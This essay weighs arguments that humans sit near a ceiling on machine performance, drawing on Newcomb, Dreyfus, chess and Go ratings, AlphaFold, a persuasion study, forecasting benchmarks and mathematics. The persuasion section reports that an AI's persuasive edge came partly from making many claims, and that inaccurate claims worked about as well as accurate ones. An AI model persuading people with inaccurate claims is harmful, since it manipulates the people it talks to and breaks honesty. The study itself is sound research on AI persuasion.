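If there is a 5% chance of losing 1,000, a precaution that would prevent a fifth of the loss saves 10 on average. It is worth buying for 5, but at a price of 50 it would be worth buying only if the probability of the loss were above 25%. A 5% chance that machines will greatly surpass us could therefore justify some safety research, even though it would not be a good reason to believe that they will. It might not justify a worldwide ban on AI research, which would cost far more.

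Shah and colleagues use the assumption of no human ceiling mainly to justify treating AI beyond the human level as "a serious possibility to prepare for". They want to anticipate severe risks even before these look likely, because waiting for clear evidence could leave too little time. Their plan extends only to systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. They expect capabilities to increase without large sudden jumps, provided that inputs such as computing power also grow gradually.

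The formula needs at least a rough probability, so an argument that establishes only prima facie plausibility can't by itself justify an expensive precaution.

The value of preparing also depends on *r*, how much the preparation would help. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares proposing specific safeguards for general AI today to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They reply that researchers have already published a lot of work on AI safety, and that waiting is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. But the number of publications doesn't show that the work will be useful, and buying a fire extinguisher early makes sense because we know how fires behave. Littman's objection is therefore stronger against safeguards for an unknown kind of mind than against those that engineers can test on present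 systems and adapt as the systems improve.

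## How have such arguments fared where they could be tested?

In a few cases, someone claimed that machines could not do a task, or that people already did it about as well as possible, and someone else later built a machine to try it. The older results went against the sceptics. The recent ones are harder to interpret, because they include tasks for which nobody knows what perfect performance would look like.

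### Newcomb, Lighthill and Dreyfus

The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in magazine articles in 1901 and 1903 that useful flying machines were probably out of reach. His best argument was about size. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that small fliers would always have the advantage, and that carrying even one person would take a new metal or a new force of nature. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, about two months after the second article.

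Newcomb's geometry was correct, but he neglected speed. Lift grows with the square of speed as well as with wing area, so the doubled machine can carry its eightfold weight by flying about 41% faster (4 × 1.41² ≈ 8). This takes about 11 times the power from an engine eight times as heavy, so the engine must deliver 41% more power per kilogram. Petrol engines were improving fast enough to do that, so no new force of nature was needed.

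In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill published a survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that the number of possibilities a program has to consider explodes as problems get bigger, so methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones. He thought programs avoided this explosion mainly where people had given them detailed knowledge of the subject. The explosion is real and defeated many programs of his day. But knowledge supplied by people turned out not to be the only remedy, since AlphaGo Zero learned which moves were worth considering by playing against itself.

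Hubert Dreyfus, who later used the first-step fallacy against AI, wrote in 1965 that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. He argued that strong players see at a glance which part of the board matters, rather than counting out moves one by one, and he doubted that programs which could only count would get very far. In 1967 a program from MIT, Mac Hack, beat him. He replied that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was probably right about how people play chess, but wrong to think that a machine would have to play in a similar way.

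Each of the three men described a real obstacle but underestimated the ways around it. That is a reason to be suspicious of any argument that a machine is impossible because one method of building it won't work.

Confidence did not predict accuracy either. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on AI's likely effects, tells the story of David Levy, an international chess master. In 1968 he made a bet with AI researchers that he would stay unbeaten by any computer for a decade, and he won it. In 1996 he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match by only 4–2, lost the rematch a year later, and then argued that a person working with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. This was true for some years, but according to the essay, the human partner had become useless by around 2013.

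### Chess, Go and protein structure

Chess programs continued to improve after Deep Blue. Shah and colleagues compare the top engine's rating in 2024, which was 3643, with the highest that any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. Both are Elo ratings. In this system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A gap of 761 points gives 98.8%.

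However, the two ratings come from separate pools, since engines are rated on games against other engines and people on games against other people. Elo ratings measure only differences within a pool, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about a game between engines. If the engines' ratings are 300 points too high relative to human ratings, the gap falls to 461 points and the engine's expected score to 93%. The engine would still win easily, but the 98.8% figure is only approximate.

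The ratings also don't measure how far the engine is from perfect chess. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with at most seven pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves against the best defence. Nobody knows how strong perfect play would be in the full game.

Go players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. Before 2016, a common guess was that a top professional would need about three or four stones to have an even chance against a perfect player. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one without a handicap. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and won. In 2019 Lee received two stones in each of two games against the Korean program HanDol and won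 one of them.

The old guess may therefore have been about right. Measured in handicap stones, the best professionals were fairly close to the limit, but a player who is two stones stronger wins nearly every even game. Whether people were "near the limit" at Go depends on whether we measure by stones or by games won.

Programs that beat everyone in ordinary games can still have strange weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly surrounding one of its groups of stones. Researchers had found the trick by training another program to look for flaws.

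Predicting protein structure is a scientific task rather than a game. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests prediction methods on proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. A score of 100 means that every amino acid in the prediction is very close to its true position. On the hardest proteins, the best teams scored around 40 or less for about a decade. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on them.

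*AI is not normal technology* gives rounder figures, about 40% and 90%, and treats 40% as the level where humans had stopped improving. But the earlier teams used computers too, so they had reached the limit of what people could do with the software of the time.

AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 experimentally determined protein structures, so it wasn't subject to the limit on systems that only imitate people. Shah and colleagues point out that many superhuman systems also use methods substantially different from ours, and take this as evidence that human abilities needn't limit those of machines.

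### Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions

A game has fixed rules, and CASP compares each prediction with a known answer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations let machines far outperform people. They thought that in many other areas chance limits how well any person or machine can do, and that people are already close to that limit.

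They predicted that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" in two such areas, "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" and "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They said this applied particularly to teams of people, and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". A reader quotes the passage in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

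Few sceptics state so clearly what would prove them wrong. The word "meaningfully" leaves some room for argument, but a machine that easily beat well-equipped teams of experts at either task would refute the prediction.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

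The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

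| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average.

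The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made in each conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

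The AI therefore resembled Bostrom's speed superintelligence. At a human pace, it was only as persuasive as a coached expert. Even so, the result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their prediction. If expert persuaders had already been near the limit of persuasiveness, extra speed and facts would have made little difference.

The prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, but most of the conversations were about opinions. The fourth experiment comes closer because it involved real money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years competed with an AI to persuade participants to donate some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. But giving pennies to a respected charity is hardly against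 one's interest in the way that worries people, such as handing one's savings to a fraudster.

Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that the human persuaders worked alone and without tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed people down. A team with a library of prepared answers would come closer to the AI's speed. Persuasion face to face, or by a trusted friend, might give different results.

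The effects also faded. Among people who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points may still matter to a campaign that can hold millions of conversations, but it does not support the idea that a machine could talk anyone into anything.

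### Forecasting

Forecasting has a longer record. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 questions about events that have not happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers. In the first comparison, expert forecasters beat the best language model. They still led in October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best model. (A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.)

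Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in spring 2026 that superforecasters still led "across the board". In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Parity here means that the two groups are statistically indistinguishable, as de Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. The institute had earlier projected parity for mid-2027, a projection cited in *AI is not normal technology*.

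On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants on the forecasting website Metaculus. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. AIs also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner. A year earlier, a bot that Metaculus entered in the summer cup came 37th out of 551.

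The cup shows that an AI can beat hundreds of keen human forecasters on questions that resolve within four months. It doesn't show that AI can beat the best people, who don't necessarily enter. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

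| Period | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. In the individual ranking, though, professional human forecasters took the top four places, ahead of every bot. Wilson published these results on 1 December 2026.

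Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by Tetlock's superforecasters, argues that nobody has tested AI properly against them. Its paper *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says that Metaculus professionals differ from its superforecasters, who work in teams. The company has invited the leading AI developers to a contest but has had no answer so far. Its *Not So Fast* objects that some questions behind the July announcement, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are nothing like the novel political questions its clients ask. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its point about teams is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams.

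Prediction markets are another kind of team, because a market price combines many people's bets. *The copier line* compared 527 entries on ForecastBench with the market price. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. One model's forecasts almost exactly followed the prices it had been shown. Such a model can score well without adding any information to what is already in the price.

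Some developers make money on these markets. Hindustan Times reports that one of the people behind Preseen, an AI forecasting firm, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the history of Kalshi, a prediction market. We would have heard about a return that high whether it came from skill or luck, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of all 527 entries.

As of December 2026, AI had roughly matched trained forecasters but had not clearly outperformed them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still held. The trend makes their prediction look less secure, since the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year.

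Parity between human and machine forecasters could mean that both have reached the ceiling, or that machines are about to overtake people. It is hard to tell which because forecasting has no absolute scale. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so we can only compare forecasters with one another. A tie between people and machines therefore doesn't show how much room is left for improvement.

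The ceiling probably also varies by question. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts sports results, which depend heavily on chance, with whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI and economics extremely well might be able to answer the second question with near certainty. Contests rarely include such questions because the organisers would have to wait decades to score them. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI firm Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

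AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* agrees with the sceptics about forecasting but predicts that AI will become wildly superhuman at most other things. It doubts that AI is superhuman at persuasion yet. It compares the sceptics' argument to saying that superintelligence won't matter because AI can't beat us at Candy Land, a children's board game that is pure luck. The comparison exaggerates the role of luck, because skill clearly matters in forecasting. But if chance does hold people and machines to the same level at forecasting, we can't infer that it does so in tasks where it plays a smaller part.

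### Mathematics

AI has progressed quickly in mathematics, where chance hardly matters and people can often check a proof they could not have found. Shah and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2024 model o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematical olympiad. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) cites OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

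de Neufville used to think that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem good at producing insights close to the frontier of human knowledge. He has changed his mind, partly because they now solve important open problems in mathematics.

A correct solution to an open problem is better than anything people had managed on that problem, so it meets the definition of superhuman cognition for one very narrow task. It doesn't make the system a better mathematician than the best humans. Developers announce the problems their systems solve and may say little about the failures. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent the concepts that later proofs depend on, and there is no agreed way to score that work.

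### Which cases do we remember?

A list of sceptics' famous failures doesn't show how often sceptics are wrong, because correct dismissals rarely become stories. People still tell the story of Newcomb because he was wrong, but they seldom talk about the scientists who rightly dismissed perpetual motion machines. If a hundred sceptics each call something impossible and ninety are right, the ten who are wrong may supply nearly all the anecdotes.

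Optimists have also been wrong. Shah and colleagues quote the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI made before 2015, which found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

Machines have won most clearly at tasks such as playing chess and Go and predicting protein structures, where a computer can score an attempt easily and reliably. That makes it easy to prove a machine has won, so we have the most evidence about the tasks that suit machines best. AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence about how well machines could run a company or settle a family quarrel.

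A close result between a human and a machine does not show that both are near a ceiling. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by only 3½ points to 2½, and chess engines became much stronger than either over the following decades. Metaculus's professional forecasters and bots are now about as evenly matched, but it will take several more years of results to find out whether forecasting has as much room above the human level as chess did.
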